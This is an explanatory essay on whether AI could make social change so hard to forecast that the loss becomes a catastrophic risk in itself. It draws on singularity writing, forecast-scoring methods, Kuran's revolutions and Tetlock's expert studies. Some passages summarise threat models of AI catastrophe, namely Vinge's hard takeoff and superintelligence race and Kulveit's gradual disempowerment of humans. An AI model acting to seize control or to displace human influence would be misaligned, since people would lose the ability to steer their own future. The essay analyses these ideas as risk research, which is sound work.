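# Can losing the ability to forecast social change be a catastrophic risk in its own right?

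## The question and where it comes from

People, firms and governments base most of their plans on guesses about one another. An apprentice guesses that employers will still want her trade in five years, and a bank guesses that courts will keep enforcing its loans. These guesses are forecasts of social change, meaning change in how large groups of people live, work, believe, govern and fight, as distinct from change in technology alone. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly asked what very capable machines might do, or what people might do with them. Fewer have asked whether AI could make social change so hard to forecast that the loss would itself be a global catastrophe or cause one, even without a sudden leap in what machines can do.

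In a hypothetical country some years from now, hardly anyone can make useful predictions about work, law or a rival state two years ahead. A nineteen-year-old choosing between courses in bookkeeping and welding cannot tell whether either will lead to a job, and the colleges cannot tell her, because last year's figures no longer help predict next year's. Parliament has rewritten employment law twice in eighteen months. Judges disagree about whether a contract between two companies' software agents binds anybody, so lawyers tell their clients to sign nothing that runs past Christmas, and landlords want the rent weekly. The rival state keeps changing how it deploys its forces. Analysts who used to put odds on its next move now offer a range too wide to use, and ministers keep the army on alert because they have no better idea. All this happens even though the AI systems in use do roughly what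 their owners ask, none has seized control of anything, and each is only a little better than the one before it.

Nobody has shown that AI would produce such a country, but the worry behind the picture has a history, mostly under the name "singularity".

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's wall

The history usually starts with one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled talking with von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped found game theory and modern computing, about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster. Ulam wrote that this trend made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which its life could not go on in any familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines.

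On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's mixed record as a forecaster. Most of his guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were right. But almost as soon as the war ended, he thought another calamity extremely likely, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that his friend took too exclusively rational a view of history, perhaps from too much game theory. Von Neumann published his own diagnosis of the times in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. He, too, located the trouble in the society around the technology. He wrote that a crisis was maturing rapidly because technical progress now had to take place in surroundings "both undersized and underorganized", as the industrial revolution had used up the geographical and political room that once made it safe.

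Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "singularity" famous and changed what it meant. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) traced his own use of the idea to a magazine piece of January 1983, but the text that later writers argue over is his *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In it he predicted that technology would create minds with greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had run into this problem first, because their work was to extrapolate. They felt an "opaque wall across the future", and the unknowable, which they had once placed millions of years away, now seemed close. The Long Now Foundation credits Vinge with applying the singularity metaphor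 to human events, and quotes Stephen Hawking on the singularity inside a black hole, where the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but wrote that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He mentioned this possibility only in a parenthesis and counted it among the futures in which no singularity takes place, but a society with more new technology than it can absorb is close to the country in the picture.

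### Bostrom's three claims and Sandberg's horizon

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used "singularity" for at least three separate claims. He called them Verticality (technological progress becomes so fast that its curve is almost vertical), Superintelligence (minds far smarter than any human come into being) and Unpredictability (nobody can know much beforehand about what comes afterwards).

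Vinge seemed to hold Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability together. Bostrom asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two turned out true and the third false. He thought this question purely verbal, though useful to settle. He also doubted Unpredictability itself. Read strictly, it means that nobody can know anything about the aftermath, and anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the central part of Bostrom's reply. Competing agents should stay partly predictable, because economic rationality constrains them. Forecasters might also be able to infer a great deal about the world after the first superintelligence from the values of the people who create it. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in a sphere, at a substantial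 fraction of the speed of light.

These are predictions about the broad shape of the distant future. Someone could be right about all of them and still have no idea whether to learn bookkeeping or welding. So Bostrom's argument is a good one against Vinge's wall, but it does not address losing the ability to forecast the next two years.

Vinge conceded some of this in his replies. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but defended a milder claim as still very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He also called Verticality a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He therefore saw both Verticality and Unpredictability as consequences of superintelligence. But if the three claims are distinct, as Bostrom treated them, Unpredictability might hold to some degree while the other two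 fail. In the scenario considered here, there is no superintelligence and change is quick but nowhere near vertical, yet forecasts have stopped working.

Another of Hanson's commentators, the writer Damien Broderick, passed on Anders Sandberg's scheme, in which one kind of singularity was the "prediction horizon", the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on because it has become too strange. Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had meant. A decade later, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the word and credited Bostrom with noticing the three main groupings. He described the "prediction horizon" as the idea that rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience, so rapid change alone could be enough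 to prevent prediction. His list also includes a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability of a system until it reaches a crisis.

After making his list, Sandberg focused on the meanings that involve growth, which he could describe with equations. These did not include the prediction horizon. Other writers continued to link unpredictability to superhuman minds. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky later divided singularity thought into three "schools", and the one concerned with prediction, the "Event Horizon" school, is associated with Vinge. Writers did much less to develop Ulam's idea that ordinary progress might outrun people's ability to carry on their affairs.

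### An argument in four premises

No author appears to have made the full case that losing the ability to forecast social change could itself be a catastrophic risk. The version below is a reconstruction. The people named so far supplied some of its parts, but none of them should be credited with the whole argument.

1. Stable societies depend on forecasts that people make of one another and of their institutions.
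2. AI could greatly weaken those forecasts.
3. The loss could go deep enough, and last long enough, to amount to a catastrophe or to cause one.
4. The harm would not be merely a by-product of some other danger.

If all four hold, losing the ability to forecast social change can be a catastrophic risk in its own right. This conclusion is only about what could happen, so someone might accept it and still think the chance very small.

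Each premise has a weakness. The forecasts in premise 1 are mostly everyday ones that nobody writes down, and the premise requires that a society not only make them but need them, so that it breaks down or becomes dangerous when they fail. People have lived through wars and revolutions in which they could foresee very little, which suggests that the need is a matter of degree. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the opposite could be true, since people can also use AI to forecast, and a society full of AI systems might become easier to predict.

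Premise 3 holds only if the loss of forecasting ability outpaces adaptation. The landlords who ask for weekly rent have adapted to being unable to predict far ahead, and a society might find thousands of similar adaptations that leave it poorer and more cautious but far from ruined.

As for premise 4, suppose the ministers in the picture misread the rival state and start a war. One can say that the war is the catastrophe and the failed forecast is only one of its causes. What "in its own right" should mean is a separate problem, but if the first three premises hold and the fourth fails, lost foresight is still a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. That conclusion would be weaker, but possibly still worrying.

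"Catastrophic risk" means the chance of harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would count even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century, but the ruin of one country's labour market would not. The term is wider than "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Premise 3 therefore requires damage across much of the world, though the damage need not be permanent. The country in the picture falls well short of that scale unless its troubles spread.

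### Two routes to catastrophe

On the *predictability route*, people lose the ability to foresee social change, and that loss itself causes the damage. AI arrives as an ordinary product. Firms adopt it at different speeds, governments rush out rules and then rewrite them, armed forces cut the time they allow for decisions, and everyone's adjustments make everyone else's predictions less reliable. No step requires an AI system to outwit its owners. Sandberg (2018) offers partial support. He treats the pace of events both as something to forecast and as something that shapes which dynamics are possible, and he warns that faster decisions may be no better if people make them on little data. Speeding up can also reduce safety where rivals are competing. These points bear on premise 2 but leave open how deep the loss could go.

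The published ideas closest to this route are accounts of slow catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two of them at length. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken economic and political systems until society collapses. In the account by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that had made them necessary. Neither account involves a sudden takeover, but the damage in them doesn't come from a loss of forecasting. People in the second account might foresee their own decline very accurately and still be unable to stop it. Jedlička objects that both accounts show a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. He adds another possibility, the "social singularity", a break in social dynamics caused by people expecting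 a technological singularity soon.

On the *capability-jump route*, AI abilities rise so abruptly that the new systems, or the people who hold them, do the damage. Vinge's "hard takeoff" is an early and extreme version. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) described a transition that might take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and compared its onset to a natural disaster. In his 1998 replies, Vinge had imagined two states running rival military programmes, each convinced that whoever reaches superintelligence first will win for good. The race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". This route also involves unpredictability, but the harm comes from what the systems and their holders do with their new power. The two governments are guessing about each other until the end, and no one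 could predict exactly what a far cleverer system would do, a point for which Yampolskiy gives a short proof.

The two accounts differ most clearly over a slow transition. Vinge had little optimism about a hard takeoff but saw many reasons for hope in a soft one, which would take years and give people some chance to think about what was happening and exert control. If the predictability argument is right, the extra years are less reassuring, because a change that took a decade, in modest steps and with every system obedient, could still do catastrophic harm if people's expectations of one another never caught up with it.

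## What forecasting social change means, and how well people do it

A demographer can say fairly exactly how many twenty-year-olds France will have in fifteen years, because nearly all of them are already alive. But she can do little better than anyone else at predicting which party they will vote for. Predictability here therefore means how well a given forecaster can foresee a given outcome a given time ahead. The claim that AI makes society less predictable could be true for bank economists but not for apprentices, or at five years but not at five weeks.

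### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has to be precise before anyone can score it, and many old forecasts were not. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. Researchers avoid this problem by asking forecasters for the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a certain date.

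They can then compute a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can do well by predicting that Iceland will not build a nuclear weapon. Forecast skill corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline, such as the historical average:

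skill = 1 − (forecast score / baseline score)

If a forecaster scores 0.15 where the baseline scores 0.20, her skill is 1 − 0.15/0.20 = 0.25, so she removed a quarter of the baseline's error. A skill of zero means she did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means she did worse. To beat an accurate average, she has to distinguish the cases where the outcome is more likely from those where it is less likely. If 12% of a group of countries will acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who says 12% for each of them is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match the frequencies, but her forecasts don't indicate which countries will acquire them.

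Skill usually shrinks the further ahead people forecast, and the forecasting horizon is the distance at which it reaches zero. Economists have measured this horizon for a few quantities. In the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel compared professional forecasts for the large industrial economies with a forecast that always gives the average. On average across countries, forecasts of growth in national output beat the average for only about two quarters ahead, and forecasts of consumer prices for about three. The difference between the two is partly an artefact, because the price forecasts were for growth over a whole year, part of which had already happened when they were made. According to *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, meteorologists seldom publish forecasts beyond their horizon, while economists have little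 agreed knowledge of where theirs lies.

Skill has a drawback as a measure of what a society might lose, because it can rise even when everybody foresees less. Suppose that history becomes a poor guide, so the baseline's score worsens from 0.20 to 0.30 while the forecaster's worsens from 0.15 to 0.21. Her skill then rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The Bundesbank tests have a related limit, since they assume that the average itself stays constant over time.

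### Three abilities that could be lost

The phrase "forecasting social change" covers at least three abilities, and a society could lose one of them and keep the rest.

*Expert forecasting* is the work of people who try to predict large trends, such as growth, public opinion, borders or the spread of weapons. Most of the evidence is about these forecasters because they usually write their forecasts down.

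Everyone relies on *everyday expectation* when they assume that their employer will pay them on Friday, that other drivers will stop at a red light, or that a court will enforce a contract. People seldom put these forecasts into words, and most are predictions that things will go on as before.

*Policy foresight* is the ability to predict the effects of one's own actions. A minister who raises the minimum wage needs to know roughly how employers will respond, but she does not need to know what the economy will look like in ten years.

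An economist who fails to predict a recession can still usually predict that her salary will arrive. Most arguments that social forecasting is impossible are about expert forecasting, and it takes some care to work out how far they apply to the other two abilities.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. The second premise seems true by logic alone, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover in 2050 would already have discovered it.

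Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* disputes that step. One possible reply is that people can foresee the outline of a discovery without its details, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. Its preferred objection is more direct. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet, so it is trivially true that nobody has it, but the definition cannot prove that any such knowledge will appear. History gives excellent grounds for expecting that it will, but this is evidence from experience, not the logical proof Popper wanted. The essay adds that even a successful argument would only show that nobody can foresee every important development, so some might still be foreseeable.

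This last objection limits the argument most. Few discoveries arrive and change how people live within three months, so Popper's reasoning hardly applies to short-range forecasts. It works better as a claim about degree, that the forecasting horizon should shorten as consequential discoveries arrive faster. Popper did not put it that way, but this version lends some support to the idea that AI could shorten the horizon.

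Popper also argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that most scientific predictions are conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they know the necessary conditions will hold. Human society is none of these things. Forecasters can't simply rely on trends either, because a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper agreed that watching trends can be useful in practice, so he left room for modest, conditional forecasts.

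He was more pessimistic about policy foresight. He thought large-scale planning to a blueprint was bound to fail because human actions have consequences that nobody can foresee. His remedy was an open society, in which citizens criticise the effects of a policy and the government changes or drops it. But this works only if people can see what a policy did before circumstances change again. A parliament that has rewritten employment law twice in eighteen months will struggle to learn anything from either version.

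### Revolutions that surprise their own leaders

A more specific obstacle is that people hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about a private one. Joining the opposition gets safer as the opposition appears to grow, so each person has some level of visible support at which they will switch sides.

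An example with ten people shows how this makes protests hard to forecast. One person protests whatever the others do. Two will join once they see two protesters, one more at three, another at four, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. Only the first person protests. But if one of the people who needed to see two becomes slightly more willing and will join after seeing one, she makes a second protester, which brings in the other person who was waiting for two. Those three bring in the next person, and soon all ten are protesting. The crowd's private opinions have hardly changed, and an observer counting protesters the day before would have seen the same number in either case.

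Kuran's evidence comes from France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. In Russia and Iran, even people with very good information and strong reasons to want to be right did not foresee the revolution. Sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the movement from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put it down. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin predicted in Switzerland at the start of 1917 that his generation would not live to see revolution in Russia.

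The same cases involve everyday expectation and policy foresight. Before 1789 the French authorities tolerated some street riots, and the rioters followed unwritten rules that limited the violence and kept them out of certain quarters. Officials concluded that riots were harmless. According to Kuran, nobody saw that order depended on the regime's willingness to enforce those rules, or that large numbers of people would join a revolt once they felt safe. In policy, Louis XVI's government and the Shah both eased repression. Kuran thinks these popular measures helped bring them down by letting people discover how many others were discontented.

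Kuran chose these revolutions because they came as a surprise, so they cannot show how often large changes are surprising. He acknowledges that some social conflicts become visible gradually and that people anticipate some big changes. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, extends the idea to the Arab Spring and to the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, though pollsters at least survey voters before elections. Some evidence also suggests that a process of this kind gets easier to predict once it has begun. Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, studied an experimental music market in which people could be swayed by one another's choices. Social influence made the winners harder to pick in advance, but the researchers could predict from the market's first stages which songs would win and how large their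 shares would be. If politics resembles that market, hidden preferences mainly rule out warning long before a change, but may still allow warning shortly before it.

People also tend to overestimate how much anyone foresaw. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth describe "creeping determinism", in which people give an event a higher probability once they hear that it has happened. Forecasts written beforehand are therefore much better evidence of foresight than memories of having seen the event coming.

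### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People read forecasts and act on them, so a forecast of social change can change its own outcome, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. Such a forecast is called self-affecting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples from digital platforms. A recommendation system predicts that someone will like a video and shows it to her, so she watches it, and the prediction comes true. A traffic app that predicts a clear road can send enough drivers there to block it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them.

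In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist even if people react to it. The difficulty had seemed to be an endless regress, which they describe in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction publishes a corrected forecast, the public reacts to the correction, and that forecast turns out wrong too.

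Take a statistics office that forecasts what share of firms in a region will freeze hiring next year. Some would do so anyway, and others will follow if they expect a general freeze. Suppose that

outcome = 0.3 + 0.5 × published forecast.

If the office publishes 0.3, the outcome is 0.45. If it corrects the forecast to 0.45, the outcome is 0.525, and correcting it to 0.525 leads to 0.5625. Each corrected forecast is still wrong, but each halves the distance to 0.6. If the office publishes 0.6, the outcome is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the forecast is right even though everyone has reacted to it.

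The general proof relies on continuity, which means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A share must be between 0 and 1, so if the office publishes 0, the outcome is at least as high as the forecast, and if it publishes 1, the outcome is no higher. Because the outcome never jumps, it must equal the forecast for some forecast from 0 to 1. A theorem from topology extends this to many quantities at once.

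Reactions with a threshold don't meet the condition. Suppose a health ministry hires emergency staff whenever the published chance of a hospital-bed shortage is 0.5 or more. The true chance is 0.2 with the extra staff and 0.8 without them. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, the ministry hires the staff and the true chance becomes 0.2. If the forecaster publishes 0.2, the ministry does nothing and the true chance is 0.8. The true chance is always one of these two numbers, so no public forecast can be correct.

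Smooth reactions do not guarantee that a correct public forecast exists either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the statistics office has to know or learn how firms react. If firms became warier of official forecasts, so that the 0.5 in the formula fell to 0.2, the correct forecast would be 0.375. An office that kept publishing 0.6 would see an outcome of 0.42.

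Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has come closest to solving this. He proved that by randomising, a forecaster can quickly learn from experience to make calibrated predictions, without knowing the reaction in advance and even when reactions jump. In the hospital example, the forecaster could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The ministry would then act half the time, shortages would occur in half of all cases, and forecasts of about 0.5 would be right on average. But they would be nearly useless, because a coin toss would decide whether the ministry hires staff. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

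His method also needs repeated trials in which the reaction stays the same, and its error shrinks as the trials accumulate. That suits a hospital scoring thousands of patients, but is much less useful to a foreign ministry facing a rival it has never seen in this position, or to anyone whose public keeps changing how it responds. Perdomo connects the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which warned policymakers that relationships in past data may break down once a government relies on them, because people revise their expectations. The same problem is therefore the central difficulty of policy foresight.

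A simpler remedy is to publish conditional forecasts, as the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. The forecaster says that the chance of a shortage is 0.8 if the ministry does nothing and 0.2 if it hires staff. Both statements stay correct after the ministry reads them. This is the kind of prediction Popper thought science could offer. But a patient or a nurse, who has to plan for what actually happens, still has to guess what the ministry will do.

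### How well experts have done

The most direct test of whether scholars can forecast social change took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams forecast twelve monthly series from the United States. The series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and explicit and implicit bias concerning African Americans, Asian Americans, and gender and careers. In May 2020, 86 teams used a little over three years of past data to submit 359 forecasts, each covering twelve months. In November, 120 teams, some of them returning, used newer data to submit 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

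The organisers compared the teams with three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes of the size seen before. In the first tournament the scientists beat all three methods on one series out of twelve, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second they beat all three on five series, all concerning racial or gender bias, but did significantly worse than the straight line on polarisation. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four of the twelve series.

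Teams did better if they used past data, kept their statistical models simple, and had a member who had published on the topic or had entered forecasting tournaments before. About half the teams used no data modelling and relied on theory or intuition. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. In a *Q&A* on Phys.org, the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who founded the Collaborative, said that a researcher may know how to explain a phenomenon without knowing how to predict its next steps.

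The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret, but also more relevant to a world of rapid change. Many of the series shifted abruptly in the first six months and then drifted back towards normal. The May forecasts stayed close to the latest figures, so they were less accurate for the first half of the year than for the second, the reverse of the usual pattern. Having newer data helped more than forecasting a nearer period. Among teams that took part in both tournaments, the average error in forecasts for November to April fell from 2.54 to 1.99 on the organisers' scale once the teams had six more months of data. But teams that revised an old forecast did no better than teams starting fresh. The study covers one country in one very strange year, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in calm times. It does suggest that when conditions shift suddenly, expertise in explaining society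 gives only a small advantage in predicting it.

The other main body of evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that these experts did better than chance, correcting popular accounts of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which say they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But specialists had trouble beating well-informed outsiders to their field, and trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the experts forecast further ahead, at a rate that varied with the region and the subject. The project had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile.

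The 2024 article reports forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 from small groups, 13 people and then 34. He asked both groups how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. He chose slow-moving subjects so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. Averaged over the three time spans, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Someone who knew the true overall frequency of change and gave it as every forecast would have scored a little under 0.08. By the formula given earlier, the specialists' skill was therefore about 0.56 and the others' about 0.25. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, compared with about 0.128 for the known frequency, and their errors grew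 two and a half times as fast with the time span as on the nuclear questions.

So some people can foresee some political changes a quarter of a century ahead, though this evidence is thin. Every nuclear change in the data comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea, and only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as specialists. Tetlock and colleagues checked how much the result owed to luck by rescoring the forecasts against hypothetical histories. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but it would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

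### Is there much ability to lose?

A sceptic could argue from this record that the worry is misplaced. If forecasts of output are useful only up to six months ahead, social scientists barely improve on straight-line extrapolation, and revolutionaries don't foresee their own revolutions, then people have never been able to forecast social change very well. On this view, AI can't take away an ability that people never had, and societies have evidently managed without it.

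This objection works well against any claim that losing expert forecasting would cause a catastrophe. It has much less force against claims about everyday expectation, because skill is measured relative to a benchmark. Suppose an employer pays wages on time in 99 months out of 100, and a worker expects this with 99% confidence. Her average Brier score is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect, but her skill against the historical average is zero because she is using that average as her forecast. If the employer starts paying on time in only 60 months out of 100, and she adjusts at once, her score worsens to 0.24, almost as bad as tossing a coin. Her skill against the historical average is still zero, but her skill against someone who gives even odds every time drops from 0.96 to 0.04. People could therefore lose nearly all their ability to plan around one another without any change in their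 skill against the historical average, the measure on which experts look so poor.

Tetlock's data give some indication of how much stability people normally take for granted. He chose countries that seemed plausible candidates for change, yet after 25 years 37 of the 42 nuclear questions and 31 of the 40 border questions had ended with no change. Experts find it hard to beat a forecast of "same as before" partly because it is so often right, and nearly everyone can make that forecast. Still, researchers have tested everyday expectations far less thoroughly than expert forecasts, so the claim that everyday expectations are much more reliable rests largely on common experience. That experience is hard to dispute in a peaceful country with working courts, but in other places people already keep their savings in cash and trust mainly their relatives.

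A long record of reliability is also weak evidence that an expectation will hold under strain. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), a study that tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats institutions as stabilised sets of expectations, which can be dependable and still change suddenly, sometimes catastrophically. The French authorities had repeatedly seen rioters keep to the rules. Their forecast was accurate as long as people believed that the regime would enforce those rules, but they could not tell from its accuracy how many people had stopped believing this.

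## What would make the loss a catastrophic risk in its own right

Going blind is a serious harm even if it leads to no other harm. Blindness can also kill someone, if she walks off a railway platform, or make her more vulnerable to existing dangers such as traffic. Or it may only be the first sign of a brain tumour, in which case restoring her sight would not save her.

A society's loss of foresight could matter in the same four ways. It could be the catastrophe itself, a sufficient cause of one, a risk factor, or only a symptom of something else that does the damage, such as very fast technical change. The question is difficult partly because "risk" has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. So two people who agree that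 lost foresight is "a catastrophic risk" may disagree about whether it is the disaster or a cause of the disaster, and they would need different evidence for each claim.

| If lost foresight is... | the evidence has to show that... |
|---|---|
| the catastrophe itself | people who cannot foresee the effects of their choices have lost most of what made their future valuable, even if no war or collapse follows |
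| enough to cause one | conditions that exist anyway, such as rivalry between armed states, turn into a global disaster once foresight fails |
| a risk factor | some other disaster is likelier without foresight than with it, all else being equal |
| only a symptom | restoring foresight would leave the harm as large as before |

### Could the loss itself be the catastrophe?

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), Ord's examples include a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Billions of people could therefore survive an existential catastrophe.

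The argument for adding lost foresight to these examples is a reconstruction. To steer their future, people have to choose actions by their likely effects. If nobody could predict the effects of a law, a treaty or an investment, people's choices would still change the future, but not in any direction they intended. If this lasted for ever, humanity would have lost control of its future, even though nobody had taken that control and parliaments could still pass laws and voters could still replace governments.

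Whether that counts as losing "potential" depends on what the word means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings. The first is the best future that is still possible. Losing foresight would not reduce potential in this sense, because people could still reach the best future by luck. Greaves rejects this meaning because a takeover by a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would still seem to be an existential catastrophe, even though the best future would remain possible. The second meaning is how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. If "best" means best in hindsight, losing foresight would not reduce potential in this sense either, because the definition assumes that people make the right choices. Greaves objects that many feared disasters are disasters precisely because nobody expects humanity to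 act so well.

She prefers to measure potential by expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value. She suggests "large" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

With this meaning, lost foresight could qualify if it lowered the expected value of the future enough. Suppose that a good long-term future is worth 100 and a poor one 10, and that people who can steer have a 70% chance of the good one. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. If people who cannot steer have only a 20% chance, the expected value is 28, a loss of 62%, which is above the 50% mark but below the 90% mark. If they still have a 60% chance, it is 64, a loss of only 12%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the smaller loss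 is not absurd, because people have never had much policy foresight, many good developments were unplanned, and a society can also steer by correcting its mistakes as they appear.

On Greaves's view of what counts as a catastrophe, losing the ability to forecast social change could itself be one, even if the harm came only from the bad futures it led to, provided that those futures followed from it fairly reliably. Most people would count the deaths in a tsunami as part of the tsunami, but when a dictatorship takes over the world for good, nearly all the harm comes in the centuries after the takeover. A rule that counted only the harm within the event would therefore exclude one of the clearest examples of a catastrophe. Greaves is more doubtful about counting harm that follows from a freak chain of events, as when someone helps a stranger across the road and this somehow leads to tyranny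 a century later.

Permanence is harder to establish. The example of the dictatorship suggests that a 99% chance of permanence is enough. But even that would require social change to outpace people's ability to learn for as long as humanity lasts, or institutions to become permanently incomprehensible. Fifty unpredictable years followed by more predictable ones would not be an existential catastrophe, unless people did something irreversible in the meantime. They might still be a global catastrophe in the wider sense, which includes harm humanity could recover from.

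### Losing foresight and losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes in detail a catastrophe that consists of people losing influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but it has less need to listen to them if it can live off oil.

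If AI takes over the work, people lose leverage in both ways. Firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not. The loss of leverage also spreads from one system to another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the end humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

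Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. If they are right, people could suffer a catastrophe of this kind without becoming poorer, which supports part of the argument about steering.

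But gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence, and people can lose influence without losing foresight. A prisoner on a fixed timetable can foresee the next ten years of his life and change almost none of it. A powerful government can change a great deal, but it can't use that power to achieve its aims if it can't foresee the results. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, kept by systems "they neither comprehend nor influence", and those are two separate losses. In their account, some might even gain foresight. A state with advanced AI could predict and prevent unrest, foreseeing its citizens' behaviour better than any government does today, while the citizens understood less and less of what the state was doing. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require a general loss of predictability, and evidence for it is not evidence that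 society is becoming harder to forecast.

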